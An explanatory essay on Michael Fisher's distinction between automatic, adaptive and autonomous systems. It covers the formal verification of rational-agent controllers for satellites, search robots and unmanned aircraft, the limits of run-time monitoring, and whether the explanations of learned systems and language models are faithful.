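# Michael Fisher on automatic and autonomous systems, and why safety depends on the reasons for a machine's choices

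## Automatic, adaptive and autonomous systems

In robotics and computer science, an autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions and acts on them without direct human intervention. Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, distinguishes such systems from automatic ones, which carry out prescribed activities, and from adaptive ones, which adjust themselves through feedback. He has argued since 2013 that to show that an autonomous system is safe, one must examine why it chooses an action as well as which action it takes.

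Fisher was previously a professor at the University of Liverpool, where he directed the Centre for Autonomous Systems Technology. He has held the Royal Academy of Engineering's Chair in Emerging Technologies since 2019, for research into why a robot might make a particular choice. He spends 40 per cent of his time on secondment to the UK government as a robotics adviser. He also works with BSI, the British standards body, and IEEE, the international engineers' association, on standards for the fail-safe design of autonomous systems.

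Fisher works in formal verification, which uses mathematics, particularly logical proof, to check whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. The check either shows that it does or produces an example of a run that breaks the requirement. Fisher applies this method to the rational agent, a piece of decision-making software whose choices rest on explicit reasons, which it ought to be able to give when someone asks. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes such an agent through its beliefs, goals and intentions. Beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Goals are what it has to bring about, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. All of these are entries in a program's memory, and the terms do not imply consciousness.

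### The definitions and their history

Autonomy, for Fisher, is a system's ability "to make its own decisions and to act on its own" and to manage both "without direct human intervention". That wording appears in the 2015 tutorial slides of Fisher and Dennis, in *Verifiable Autonomy*, together with three kinds of decision-making:

- *Automatic*: the system carries out "a number of fixed, and prescribed, activities". It may have options, but these are "generally fixed in advance".
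- *Adaptive*: the system improves its performance using feedback from its environment. Engineers typically build it with "tight continuous control and optimisation", as in a feedback controller.
- *Autonomous*: the system decides on the basis of its "(belief about its) current situation at the time of the decision". The environment still counts, but "internal motivations/beliefs are key".

A year earlier, in a short article for the University of Liverpool, Fisher had defined autonomy as the ability to decide what to do and when to do it. He put the simpler machines of the day into a single class, "pre-programmed to adapt to environmental stimuli", which the 2015 slides split in two. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 paper by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, gives the fullest version of the distinction. It adds that an automatic system's options "follow a rigid cycle",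 whereas an autonomous system may "step away from the environment" and decide differently, perhaps because it judges its sensors to be inaccurate.

Two later talks by Fisher, *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics* (2019) and *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2021), repeat the 2015 text almost word for word. The one visible change is that they call internal beliefs and motivations "important", where he had called them "key" in 2015 and "crucial" in 2018, and this is probably only a change in phrasing. The 2023 textbook by Louise Dennis and Fisher, *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, keeps the three kinds of system and describes them in more detail. An automatic system there follows a script with little or no room to deviate. An adaptive system responds quickly and closely to its inputs, usually through feedback loops that engineers describe with differential equations. An autonomous system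 may have many reasons for a choice, often invisible from outside, and immediate events around it need not drive what it does.

The word "autonomy" has two senses here. In the talks it covers all three kinds of system, so an automatic system is one sort of autonomous system. In the book, Dennis and Fisher distinguish autonomy from the other two kinds. Unless the context shows otherwise, "autonomous system" below means only the third kind.

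How much a human takes part is a separate question. Fisher often shows an aerospace scale, PACT, which runs from level 0, where a person does the whole task apart from the actual operation, to level 5, where the system chooses and acts by itself. Other current definitions cover much the same thing. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) reports one that requires a system to make and execute a decision towards a goal without full, direct human control. Fisher's third kind of system instead concerns how the machine arrives at its choice. A machine could therefore be at the top of such a scale and still be automatic in his sense, since a fixed script can run well with nobody watching.

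### Vacuum cleaners, cars and pilots

Most machines people give as examples of autonomous systems are not autonomous in this sense. In his 2014 article, Fisher called robot vacuum cleaners, aircraft autopilots and automated parking "not even particularly autonomous", because they respond to changes around them in ways their makers programmed. Cruise control and lane control follow a path while the driver makes the big decisions.

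Fisher's clearest example is aviation. An autopilot can hold an aircraft on a path, keep it level in changing conditions and plan a route around obstacles. The human pilot decides where to go, when to divert and what to do in an emergency. Fisher's rational agent takes over the pilot's decisions and leaves the autopilot's work to conventional control software. Autopilots have long allowed hands-free flight, so the aircraft becomes autonomous only when the agent takes over these decisions.

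Dennis and Fisher draw the same distinction using a legged robot that walks in a straight line over tarmac, ice and sand. It takes smaller, slower steps on the ice and lifts its legs higher on the sand. This behaviour is flexible, but they would not call the robot autonomous unless it could also leave its line, for example to examine an object of interest.

The distinction is harder to draw for road vehicles. The same book treats obstacle avoidance and driving within a lane as essentially adaptive, and choosing a route as one of the high-level decisions that software is taking over from drivers. Yet the talks list planning a route around obstacles among the things a mere autopilot does. A detour around an obstacle counts as adaptation and a detour around a traffic jam as a decision, but the examples do not establish where the boundary between them lies.

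### Where the line falls

Dennis and Fisher concede that the line between deciding for oneself and following a script or adapting is "often difficult to draw", particularly for someone who does not want the definition to depend on how engineers implemented the system. They then treat autonomy as a matter of degree. The better a system copes with uncertain surroundings, and with situations its designers did not foresee or only partly specified, the more autonomous people usually consider it.

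This test differs from the one in the three definitions, because beliefs and goals are inside the machine, whereas coping with surprises shows in its behaviour. A system might pass one test and fail the other. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) also treats the boundary as "not black and white", and separates the *level* of autonomy from its *scope*. A vacuum cleaner that crosses a room and avoids the furniture has a smaller scope than one that also schedules its cleaning so as not to disturb the household. The greater scope does not establish whether the második machine has beliefs and goals in any useful sense. The same paper says that a thermostat could be said to have the goal of keeping a room at a fixed temperature, but adds that its behaviour is too simple for this description to be useful.

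In the 2018 workshop paper, Fisher and colleagues offer a behavioural test, using an example they call simplistic. An adaptive system shown the same situation repeatedly will make the same decision every time, though it may recognise the situation faster. An autonomous system could choose differently after several repetitions. But a program that merely counts repetitions and changes its decision on the fifth would also pass this test, as would an ordinary feedback controller that adds up past errors, since its response to a given reading depends on earlier ones. An engineer has to examine the internal workings of such systems to tell them apart from a rational agent.

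### Plans that a programmer wrote

The way these agents are programmed raises a harder objection. Fisher, Dennis and Webster use Gwendolen, a language in which the programmer mainly writes the agent's initial beliefs and its plans. A plan is a rule with conditions. In their example, an agent whose goal is to eat, and which believes it has money but no food, goes to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and records that it has eaten. According to *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020), programmers using languages of this family typically supply the plans before the program runs, and the program then selects one to suit the situation.

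An automatic system's options are "generally fixed in advance", and the rational agent's plans are also written beforehand, so the agent starts to look like an automatic system with a long list of options. Fisher said in a 2021 talk that in a predictable environment engineers can list every decision the system might need to make and "pre-code answers", but that uncertain environments call for something else. The agent's plans look much like pre-coded answers, which strengthens the worry that the agent is just an automatic system.

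Fisher's texts do contain the parts of a reply. The programmer fixes a stock of plans, but the agent's beliefs and goals at the time determine which plan runs and which goal it serves. Fisher, Dennis and Webster count deliberation as a core component of these languages, by which they mean the ability to switch between goals and between ways of selecting plans at any time. The 2015 slides give the example of an agent landing a spacecraft with two goals, to land soon and to stay aloft until landing is safe. The agent must keep revising its information about the terrain and weighing the goals against each other, so the same plans could produce very different flights.

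The options do not all have to exist beforehand, either. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher explained that separate, lower-level modules do the planning, and that the agent calls them before choosing between the plans they produce. He and his co-authors acknowledged in the 2013 article that they had not considered planning and learning in any detail. *Adaptive Cognitive Agents* (2023), by Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues including Fisher, describes agents that track whether their actions still work as expected, learn new descriptions of those actions and patch the affected plans while running.

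The definition relies mainly on beliefs and goals, since many of Fisher's agents run on hand-written plans alone. If two controllers behaved identically, but one was built as a long table of conditions and responses and the other as an agent with beliefs, goals and plans, only the agent would count as autonomous. The definition therefore depends on how engineers built the system, a dependence that the 2023 book expressed hope of avoiding. That may be acceptable to someone whose work is inspecting programs.

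### A car with a colour-swapping sensor

Astrid Rakow, a computer scientist at the University of Oldenburg, has tried to define exactly what it means for a choice to rest on a belief. Her formal account first appeared in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (2022) ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). In *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023), Rakow calls a decision autonomous if it is the rational choice given what the system currently believes. An automatic decision follows a rule and need not make sense given those beliefs.

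In her model, a belief $B$ is a set of alternative realities, each with a past, a present and a predicted future. The system tries out strategies inside those realities. A strategy is dominant if it achieves goals at least as far down the system's prioritised list as any rival. The set $\text{bestAct}(B)$ contains the actions that some dominant strategy would take at the point where the system believes itself to be. An action $a$ is an autonomous decision when $a \in \text{bestAct}(B)$.

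Her running example is a car that wants to turn across the path of another car. The turning car knows that red cars are fast and blue cars slow, and in this model the turn is safe only if the other car is fast. But its colour sensor permanently swaps red and blue, and the car trusts it. An engineer who knows about the fault could leave the car's beliefs unchanged and add a crude rule that makes it turn when it thinks the other car is blue and drive straight on when it thinks the other car is red.

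| Other car | What the car believes | Autonomous decision | Automatic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, fast | Blue, slow | Drives on, missing a safe turn | Turns safely |
| Blue, slow | Red, fast | Turns and risks a collision | Drives on safely |

In both cases, the autonomous car reasons flawlessly but makes the wrong choice, while the automatic car acts against its own beliefs and makes the right one. Rakow concludes that autonomous decisions are not necessarily better.

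The example also shows that Fisher's definition is loose, because the engineer's rule begins with what the car *thinks* it sees, so the automatic car also decides on the basis of a belief about its situation. Rakow does not count its decision as autonomous because the action does not follow from the content of that belief together with the car's goals. On her test, a plan yields an autonomous decision whenever it picks an action that follows from the agent's own beliefs and goals, no matter who wrote the plan or when. This answers the objection about pre-written plans more neatly than Fisher's texts do, although the test would also count a bare table of responses as autonomous if every entry happened to match the agent's beliefs and goals. Rakow does not offer it as a definition of autonomous systems in general, and she leaves aside independence and the ability to reflect.

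Fisher and colleagues propose giving an agent a model of its own components so that it can notice problems such as a sensor whose updates have dropped from 20 a second to 10. They acknowledge that wrong data that arrive on time are a harder problem. A sensor that always swaps colours still delivers readings at the right rate and in the right form, so the agent would need other evidence to catch the error. When Rakow changes the example so that the sensor errs only at the start, the car sees the true colour after moving one step, revises its belief and makes the right choice autonomously.

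Uncertainty can make the autonomous car fail even when its sensor recovers. In another variant, the car does not know which of two positions it started from. It should turn now if it started from one and drive on if it started from the other, so it has no rational way to choose. An engineer who knows the starting position can still write a rule that works.

Rakow nevertheless expects autonomous systems to deal better with new situations. An automatic system can meet an event that none of its rules covers, and its designers must work out in advance every case in which each rule should fire and whether the response would be appropriate. Many of those cases are rare, so the rules are hard to validate in use. An autonomous system extrapolates from its model of the world, so it can reach a sensible decision about a case nobody listed, and engineers can monitor the quality of its extrapolations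 while it runs. This argument is based on how the systems are designed, with no trial to support it, and it assumes that someone has already built a robust model of the world. It is also an objection to Fisher's simplest agents, because an agent that only selects among hand-written plans cannot respond to an event that none of them covers.

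## Why assurance should examine the reasons for a choice

Fisher's argument for examining a machine's reasons starts, like Rakow's case for autonomous systems, from events that nobody listed in advance. Engineers who must show that a machine is safe usually list its hazards. In his 2021 talk *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher pointed out that they often assume that the list is finite, that they can complete it beforehand and that it will not change during the system's life. Where those assumptions hold, engineers can assess and reduce each hazard.

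They also leave little for an autonomous system to do. In *Remote Inspection*, a talk on inspection robots, Fisher (2021) asked whether engineers know enough about the environment to describe everything that can go wrong. If they do, they can script every decision, existing methods of assurance suffice, and they probably do not need autonomy. Otherwise, the script will have gaps, and someone or something must decide what to do when the machine meets a situation the script does not cover.

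A human operator could sometimes make the machine's decisions, but Fisher expects communication links to fail at some point, and some machines are out of reach most of the time. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a satellite in low Earth orbit, which circles the planet in about 90 minutes and is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass. The machine then has to decide for itself. Engineers cannot check its decisions one by one, because they cannot list the situations it will face, but they have the software that will make the decisions. Fisher concludes that they should verify the decision-making process, including why it arrives at a decision.

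A second argument comes from aviation and does not depend on unforeseen hazards. The 2013 article *Verifying Autonomous Systems* observes that a safety case for an aircraft usually assumes, with little further analysis, that the pilot will try to keep it safe if given suitable information. When software replaces the pilot, engineers can inspect the software's intentions in detail, so they can attempt to prove that it will try to keep the aircraft safe rather than assume it.

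The first argument is incomplete, because a system that reasons well in every situation engineers can describe might still reason badly in others. Fisher's method addresses part of this problem.

### One layer for decisions

The method needs a machine that makes its high-level decisions in one identifiable component. In a hybrid agent architecture, a rational agent decides where to go or which fault to deal with, conventional control systems work out the movements, and the hardware carries them out. The agent monitors progress and steps in again only if a new situation arises, a new decision is due or the control system behaves irregularly.

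The 2013 article proposes a different kind of check for each layer: formal verification for the agent, mathematical analysis and simulation for the control systems, and physical tests for the hardware. Formal verification suits the agent because the agent works with a limited number of distinct facts, whereas the control systems work with continuous quantities. On the satellite that Dennis and colleagues studied, for example, the control system might register a fuel pressure of 65.3. An intermediate program called the "abstraction engine" turns readings like this into facts the agent can use, such as that a thruster is broken.

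An older approach combines the decisions and the equations of motion in one model, a hybrid automaton. Dennis and colleagues argue that these models scale poorly as the decisions become more complex, so engineers often simplify the decision-making to keep the proof manageable. Their own method simplifies the physics instead.

### Checking every run of the program

Program model checking runs the program itself, whereas ordinary model checking explores a mathematical model that may differ from the program. Fisher's group uses Agent JPF, an extension of NASA's Java PathFinder. It executes the agent on a modified Java virtual machine and tests the requirement at each state. Wherever two or more things could happen next, it follows one branch, then goes back and follows the others.

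Much of the branching comes from the outside world. Engineers read the code to find every perception the agent could receive, then replace the sensors with a test environment that supplies perceptions at random. The checker explores all the combinations, including some that look absurd. Dennis and colleagues, for example, checked a cruise-control agent in the case where the driver brakes and accelerates at once, which a faulty sensor could report. In the satellite study, they limited the checking by assuming that reasoning takes no time, so perceptions change only when the agent acts.

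Engineers therefore do not have to imagine every awkward sequence of events, but they still have to supply a finite list of perceptions the agent can receive. If something unforeseen knocks a satellite off its path, the proof covers the case as long as the agent receives the listed perception that it is off its path. The proof does not cover dangers the agent has no term for.

### The central property

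The 2013 article proposes to prove that the agent never knowingly chooses something dangerous. In symbols:

$$\Box\big(B(\varphi \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{bad}) \Rightarrow \neg I\varphi\big)$$

$B$ means "the agent believes" and $I$ means "the agent intends". $\Box$ means "at all future moments", $\Diamond$ means "at some future moment", $\Rightarrow$ means "if … then" and $\neg$ means "not". So at every moment, if the agent believes that achieving $\varphi$ eventually leads to something bad, it does not intend $\varphi$.

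A conventional safety proof would show $\Box\neg\text{bad}$, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Fisher and his co-authors don't attempt this because nobody has a precise model of the real world, so nobody can be certain what an action will cause. They also want to judge the agent roughly as people judge one another. In their view, a person behaves safely if the person considers all the information they have and competently makes the safest decision they think possible.

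The formula is better read as a template than as something the tool checks directly. In the specification language that Dennis and colleagues define, $B$ applies only to simple facts, such as that a thruster is broken, and not to beliefs about what will eventually follow. Engineers have to write a concrete version for each machine. For the cruise-control agent it was

$$\Box(A\,\text{accelerate} \Rightarrow B\,\text{safe})$$

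where $A$ means that the agent performs the action. The car accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front.

This version is stricter than the template because the cruise-control agent must believe that it is safe before it acts. An office robot with no concept of a wet floor would satisfy the template even while driving across one, because it would not believe that anything bad would follow.

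### A search robot and a satellite

The simplest of the article's three cases is a robot that searches for survivors after a disaster such as an earthquake. Its requirement is

$$\Box\big(B\,\text{can\_leave} \Rightarrow (B\,\text{found} \lor B\,\text{area\_empty})\big)$$

where $\lor$ means "or". If the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. Each time the robot asks for perceptions, the test environment reports either that it sees a person or that it does not, and the checker follows both branches. The requirement held.

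The robot could still leave someone behind, because its sensors might miss a person under the rubble. The 2013 article does not count this as an error by the agent, which made the best decision it could with the information it had. To prove that the robot eventually finds the actual survivor, Dennis and colleagues also assumed that the sensors detect a person exactly when the robot is in the same square of a three-by-three grid, that the robot is always where it believes it is, and that the person stays still. The proof fails if the person can move. In a simulation, that assumption might have been hidden in the code, but anyone who reads the theorem can see it.

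For a satellite that has to stay on a path, engineers would like to prove that it always believes it is on the path. They cannot, because something may push it off. They can divide the problem instead. The sensors must ensure that the satellite eventually notices, which needs a separate analysis. The agent must then form an intention to return:

$$\Box(B\,\neg\text{on\_path} \Rightarrow \Diamond I\,\text{on\_path})$$

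The checker verified this second part. It also verified a weaker guarantee for thrusters that the satellite cannot repair, which is that eventually the agent either always believes it is on the path or has told ground control about the problem.

The most useful result came when the team tried and failed to prove that the satellite would always get back to its path, and found bugs in the agent as a result. One bug involved a broken fuel line. A leak from the line can push the satellite off its path, and the agent then has to switch fuel lines and plan a way back. If a message telling the satellite to go somewhere else arrived during this process, the agent could end up trying to move to two places at once.

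The developers had already tested the satellite code in simulation, with a "gremlin" program that inserted hardware failures, and on a physical test rig where they could push the satellites off course by hand. Model checking still exposed cases the agent could not handle, such as a thruster that broke again after a repair, and Dennis and colleagues added plans to deal with them.

### An aircraft and the Rules of the Air

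Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, wrote an agent with 44 plans to fly an unmanned aircraft. They checked it against three of the UK's Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots follow:

- When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each must turn right: $\Box(B\,\text{approaching} \Rightarrow B\,\text{direction(right)})$.
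- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise: $\Box\big((B\,\text{changing\_heading} \land B\,\text{near\_aerodrome} \land \neg B\,\text{told\_otherwise}) \Rightarrow \neg B\,\text{direction(right)}\big)$, where $\land$ means "and".
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission: $\Box(B\,\text{taxiing} \Rightarrow B\,\text{clearance\_given})$.

The agent satisfied all three, although the first two can conflict when another aircraft appears head-on near an aerodrome. Both formulas can hold only if the agent never has all the relevant beliefs at once, and its plans put avoiding a collision ahead of navigation. When the team deliberately removed that priority, the checker detected the resulting error, in which the aircraft would start to turn right and then turn left to navigate.

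The team also built a simpler controller that had no beliefs and reacted to conditions without reasoning about them. It satisfied the same three rules. Checking it took milliseconds, while checking the agent took minutes or hours.

The agent's beliefs matter more when it must account for the other pilot's intentions. Suppose the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, a sign that it is about to turn left. Turning right would then make a collision more likely, so a sensible pilot would break the rule and turn left. Webster and colleagues added plans for this and replaced the first requirement with three: the agent must turn left if it believes the other aircraft intends to go left, right if it believes the other aircraft intends to go right, and right if it does not know. The new agent satisfied all three requirements. Whether a left turn is correct now depends on what the agent believed, which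 an observer could not tell from the turn alone. Of the three cases, this one best supports Fisher's emphasis on why a machine acts.

"If the agent taxis, it believes it has clearance" does not mean that the agent taxis *because* it has clearance. An agent that set off on a timer, and always happened to have clearance by then, would satisfy the formula in ordinary use. But the checker also explores runs in which clearance never arrives, and there the agent would taxi without the belief and violate the formula. A successful check therefore shows that the agent would not taxi without believing it has clearance, which is a large part of what people mean by a reason.

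A later study by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, found a fault in an agent's beliefs that simulated flights had missed. The study extended the work to 23 properties, some of them from interviews with experts on good piloting. One property required the agent to eventually delete each belief about its fuel level. The agent received fuel updates at three points in a flight but deleted the old belief at only two, so it could hold two different beliefs about its fuel level at once and approve a route for which it had too little fuel. In the simulated flights the aircraft always carried enough fuel, so the agent behaved correctly even though its grounds for doing so were faulty.

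The Rules of the Air are about 15,000 words long, and the first study chose three rules that were clear and relevant. Others are ambiguous or involve ideas such as likelihood, so Fisher and colleagues call this kind of check necessary but not sufficient for confidence in an autonomous aircraft.

### When the beliefs are false

An agent that reasons perfectly can still cause harm if its beliefs are false, as Rakow's car with the colour-swapping sensor does. Fisher and his co-authors accept this, and say engineers should ask separately whether the system makes only correct choices given its beliefs and how accurate and reliable those beliefs are. The 2013 article deals only with the first question. Separating the questions also helps investigators distinguish an agent that was mistaken from one that knew of the danger.

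Much of an aircraft's safety depends on the second question. In the extended aircraft study, three different rules about avoiding other aircraft became the same formula: if the agent believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes it has switched to emergency avoidance. The proof assumes that the sensor detects the intruder, a separate planner finds a safe route, and the flight controls follow it.

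Webster and colleagues also tried to verify a rule about actual distance, that an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from others, which required an explicit model of the airspace. In their model the two aircraft came no closer than 1,129 feet, but a detailed flight simulator gave 820 feet for the same manoeuvre. The model had let the aircraft turn instantly. With a realistic rate of turn, its figure fell to 929 feet. All three distances satisfied the rule, but the original discrepancy of 309 feet was more than half the required separation.

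More detail can also make a check less thorough. If the model contains only a sensor that either reports an intruder or doesn't, the checker can test both cases. A realistic simulation might never produce a head-on approach, so the checker would never test the agent's response to one. Webster and colleagues suggest using several models with different amounts of detail.

Fisher said in the 2021 talk that all probabilistic models of real environments are wrong, often very wrong, and that nobody knows by how much. If he is right, engineers cannot expect the analysis of a machine's beliefs to be as certain as the proof about its choices. He recommends combining the proof with simulation of the control systems and practical tests of the whole machine.

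A machine can also have accurate beliefs and reason soundly while pursuing a poor goal. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017), Fernandes, Custodio, Fisher and colleagues verified a simulated taxi that has to choose what to hit when it cannot avoid a crash. It chooses the obstacle likely to do the least damage to the vehicle. The proof shows that the taxi follows this criterion, but people might reasonably want it to consider who could get hurt as well.

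### The cost of a proof

If an agent can receive $n$ independent yes-or-no perceptions, there are $2^n$ combinations each time they can change. Ten perceptions give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Published run times show how quickly the work grows:

| What the team checked | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite reaches its position, no thruster failures | 33 | 10 s |
| Satellite reaches its position, one thruster may break but is repairable | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
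| Satellite reaches its position or believes a thruster is broken, any of three may break | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Coordinating agent directs four satellites from a square into a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |
| Aircraft deletes old fuel beliefs | 365 | 1 h 58 min 46 s |

The satellite figures come from Dennis and colleagues, who used a dual-core laptop, and the aircraft figure comes from the extended study by Webster and colleagues. Verification time does not depend only on the number of states, because some states take much longer to generate than others. Dennis and colleagues called their verification technology "very *slow*" and had to restrict the possible perceptions in most of their experiments. When they tried to prove that the satellite would recover from faults in any of its three thrusters, the problem became too large, so they allowed only one to fail.

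In the 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, Fisher said that an agent's rules stay relatively transparent as their number grows, but the proofs scale less well. His solution is to keep the agent as small as possible and leave the detail to lower layers. Asked about a system with 100,000 rules, he said he hoped a suitable logical language would reduce them to 1,000 or even 100.

Keeping the agent small makes the proof feasible, but it also leaves some choices to components the proof doesn't cover. The aircraft's agent decides to avoid an intruder but leaves the route to the planner. If the planner has to weigh a safer route against a shorter one, it is making the kind of choice whose reasons Fisher wants engineers to examine.

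### Stopping bad actions at run time

Another option is run-time verification, in which a second program monitors the system as it operates and raises an alarm if the system breaks a requirement. This takes less computation because the monitor checks only the run that actually happens, not the huge number of possible runs.

In a 2021 talk, Fisher said it was "far too popular" to build an autonomous system, let it act freely and use a monitor to flag anything bad that it does or is about to do. He objects to relying on monitoring alone, but his own scheme allows monitors for the control systems.

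His argument about hazards suggests one reason for the objection. People have to list the hazards in advance, and the monitor may miss any they leave out. An alarm may also come too late. If a monitor stops an aircraft from turning right, the aircraft still needs another course, and by then there may be no good one left.

Some robots have a "governor" that can block actions. Fisher told Muehlhauser that a governor can be seen as another agent making high-level decisions about what to permit. On that view, it needs verification too. But a governor with a few simple rules may be much easier to verify than the system it supervises, which is a good reason to use one in addition to verifying that system.

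## Explaining why, and the problem of learned systems

Engineers verify a rational agent before it goes into service. After it has acted, an operator, a bystander or an accident investigator may want to know why, and Fisher requires the agent to be able to explain its actions to them. On a slide headed "No Psychiatrists for Robots?" in his 2019 talk, he argued that engineers can, at least in principle, examine a machine's programming to find out what choices it has and why it makes particular ones.

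This requirement combines three abilities: having explicit reasons, recording them, and explaining them in a way the listener understands. A machine can have one without the others. A Gwendolen agent deletes a belief once its sensors stop reporting it, so the reason for an action may be gone by the time anyone asks. Another machine might log every step in a form that only its programmers can read. A third might give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision.

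### Explanations from the agent's own records

In a 2019 talk, Fisher described explanation as "free" in a rational agent, because the agent already decides by reasoning about explicit goals and beliefs and records the other options and reasons it explored. Engineers can use that record like an aircraft's black box, for investigators, or to answer questions such as "why did you do that?" and "what will you do next, and why?"

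The explanation is trustworthy because it uses the same entries that produced the choice. If a plan requires a clear path, the agent runs it only when its memory contains the belief that the path is clear. An engineer can remove that belief and check that the plan is no longer available.

Turning the record into an explanation still takes work. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019) observed in *The "Why did you do that?" Button* that people often recommend this kind of agent because it could in principle explain itself, but that few researchers had built one that did. Their team, which included Fisher, built a prototype for Gwendolen.

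The prototype started as a tool for debugging. It logs events such as a change in the agent's beliefs, the set of plans that fit the situation and the plan the agent selects. Storing the changes, rather than a full copy of the agent's memory at every step, keeps the log from slowing the program much. When a user asks a question, the prototype works backwards through the log using a few rules:

- The agent performed an action because it had selected a plan that contained the action.
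- It selected the plan because something triggered it, such as a new goal, and the plan's conditions held at the time.
- It had a goal because a plan set that goal or the programmer supplied it at the start.
- It held a belief because its sensors reported it, a plan added it or the programmer supplied it at the start.

An agent may switch between several intentions, so the prototype numbers them and follows only the one that led to the action. It could trace most answers back to the start of the program, but few users would want that, so it stops at the reason for selecting a plan or forming an intention. The user can then ask for more.

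In one example, a user asks why a robot performed the action `lift_rubble`. The robot's answer includes its belief that it was at position (5, 5). The user can click on that belief to ask why the robot held it. By the rules above, the answer will be a sensor report, a plan or the programmer's initial settings.

The raw log would be a poor explanation. One extract uses seven entries to record a robot adopting the goal of holding some rubble. For each application, programmers also have to write a dictionary that translates the agent's internal terms into English, so that `state(X)` becomes "the robot is in state X".

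Koeman and colleagues tried the button on a program for an unmanned aircraft that inspects oil rigs and chooses a path between a rig's legs according to the wind and the tolerance for risk. They did not formally test it on users. The program's developers said the explanations would be useful to the intended users, who are experts in flying such aircraft and inspecting offshore structures. This is weak evidence that the users would understand the explanations, because the developers already knew how the program worked.

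The prototype also cannot answer "why not?" questions, which the team left for later. Someone who asks why the aircraft took one route often wants to know why it didn't take another. If two plans fit the situation, Gwendolen by default chooses whichever comes first in the program. The prototype would explain the choice by listing the conditions that the chosen plan met, although the other plan met its own conditions too. The log contains both plans, so a better version could report that the chosen plan came first in the program, but that reason probably wouldn't satisfy the user.

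An agent's explanations also don't cover how a neural network interprets sensor data. In his 2021 talk, *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher recommended machine learning for recognising patterns and adapting, and symbolic agents for decisions and explanations. In a robot built this way, a neural network might classify the path as clear. The agent could then explain that it moved because it believed the path was clear, based on what its sensors reported. But if the network had mistaken a glass door for an open doorway, the agent couldn't explain why.

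### The case against learned decision-makers

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that someone wrote. A neural network, the most common kind, stores what it has learned as a large collection of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. The 2013 article *Verifying Autonomous Systems* accepts that neural networks can act autonomously and so count as agents, but objects that the reasons for their actions are often "quite opaque", which makes the systems hard to develop, control and analyse. It still allows for neural networks in the control layer, below the rational agent.

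Fisher was apparently blunter in a lecture at Lancaster University in December 2017. According to *Responsible Autonomy*, an attendee's account, he called it irresponsible to use learning systems whose decisions nobody can audit. The attendee paraphrases him as saying that a few successful tests don't show what such a system will do in the real world.

Engineers often train controllers by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, sometimes using a model of the environment. By 2021 Fisher had added the objection that even small errors in that model can have huge effects on such a system, so evidence that relies on the model is weak. Making the network easier to read would not solve this, because the model of the environment could still be wrong.

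In *Insulating Robotics from an AI Winter*, Fisher (2025) extended the argument to all data-driven AI, including the large language models behind chatbots. He wrote that any argument that such a system is correct is only probabilistic and usually depends on an unknown distribution of data. If a system makes the right choice in 99.9 per cent of test cases, that figure applies to a robot's working life only if the robot meets the same mix of cases, and nobody knows whether it will. Fisher concluded that symbolic components, such as rule-based systems, should make all critical decisions because engineers can verify them strongly. He also saw promise in "neuro-symbolic" designs, which combine the two approaches.

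According to the same article, the practical uses of AI "appear limited" to recognising and generating patterns. That view is out of date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, a report on the abilities that models need for AI research and development. This research and development requires a system to plan, act, notice mistakes and try again, which goes well beyond recognising patterns.

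Fisher's point about guarantees still holds. A system that completes most of its tasks may do anything in the rest, and a higher success rate would not limit how badly it could fail. A more capable system can also do more damage before anyone notices.

Capability also matters when choosing between the two kinds of system, though. A learned system might cope with an unforeseen situation for which a rational agent has no plan. The proof about the agent also takes its beliefs as given, and those beliefs may come from a neural network. The safety of the whole machine is therefore still a matter of probability, even if engineers follow Fisher's advice. They gain a proof about one part of the machine and a better chance of finding out which part failed. Those are good reasons to use a symbolic agent where one can do the job, but they don't establish that one always can.

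### Whether language models give their real reasons

Asking a language model why it gave an answer does not reliably overcome the problem of opacity. The model will reply more fluently than the Gwendolen prototype, but it generates its explanation as more text, and nothing in its design guarantees that the explanation matches what produced the answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether these explanations help an observer predict what a model will do. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and each model gave an answer and an explanation. The team then took a second case from the same data, differing from the first in at most two details, and asked five other models to predict the original model's answer to it. Each predictor tried once without the explanation and once with it. The test used 7,000 pairs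 of cases, on subjects including health, business and ethics.

The team measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictors were right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, the gain would be one third, because the explanation would have removed 10 of the 30 percentage points of error. The gain would be 1 for a perfect explanation and 0 for a useless one.

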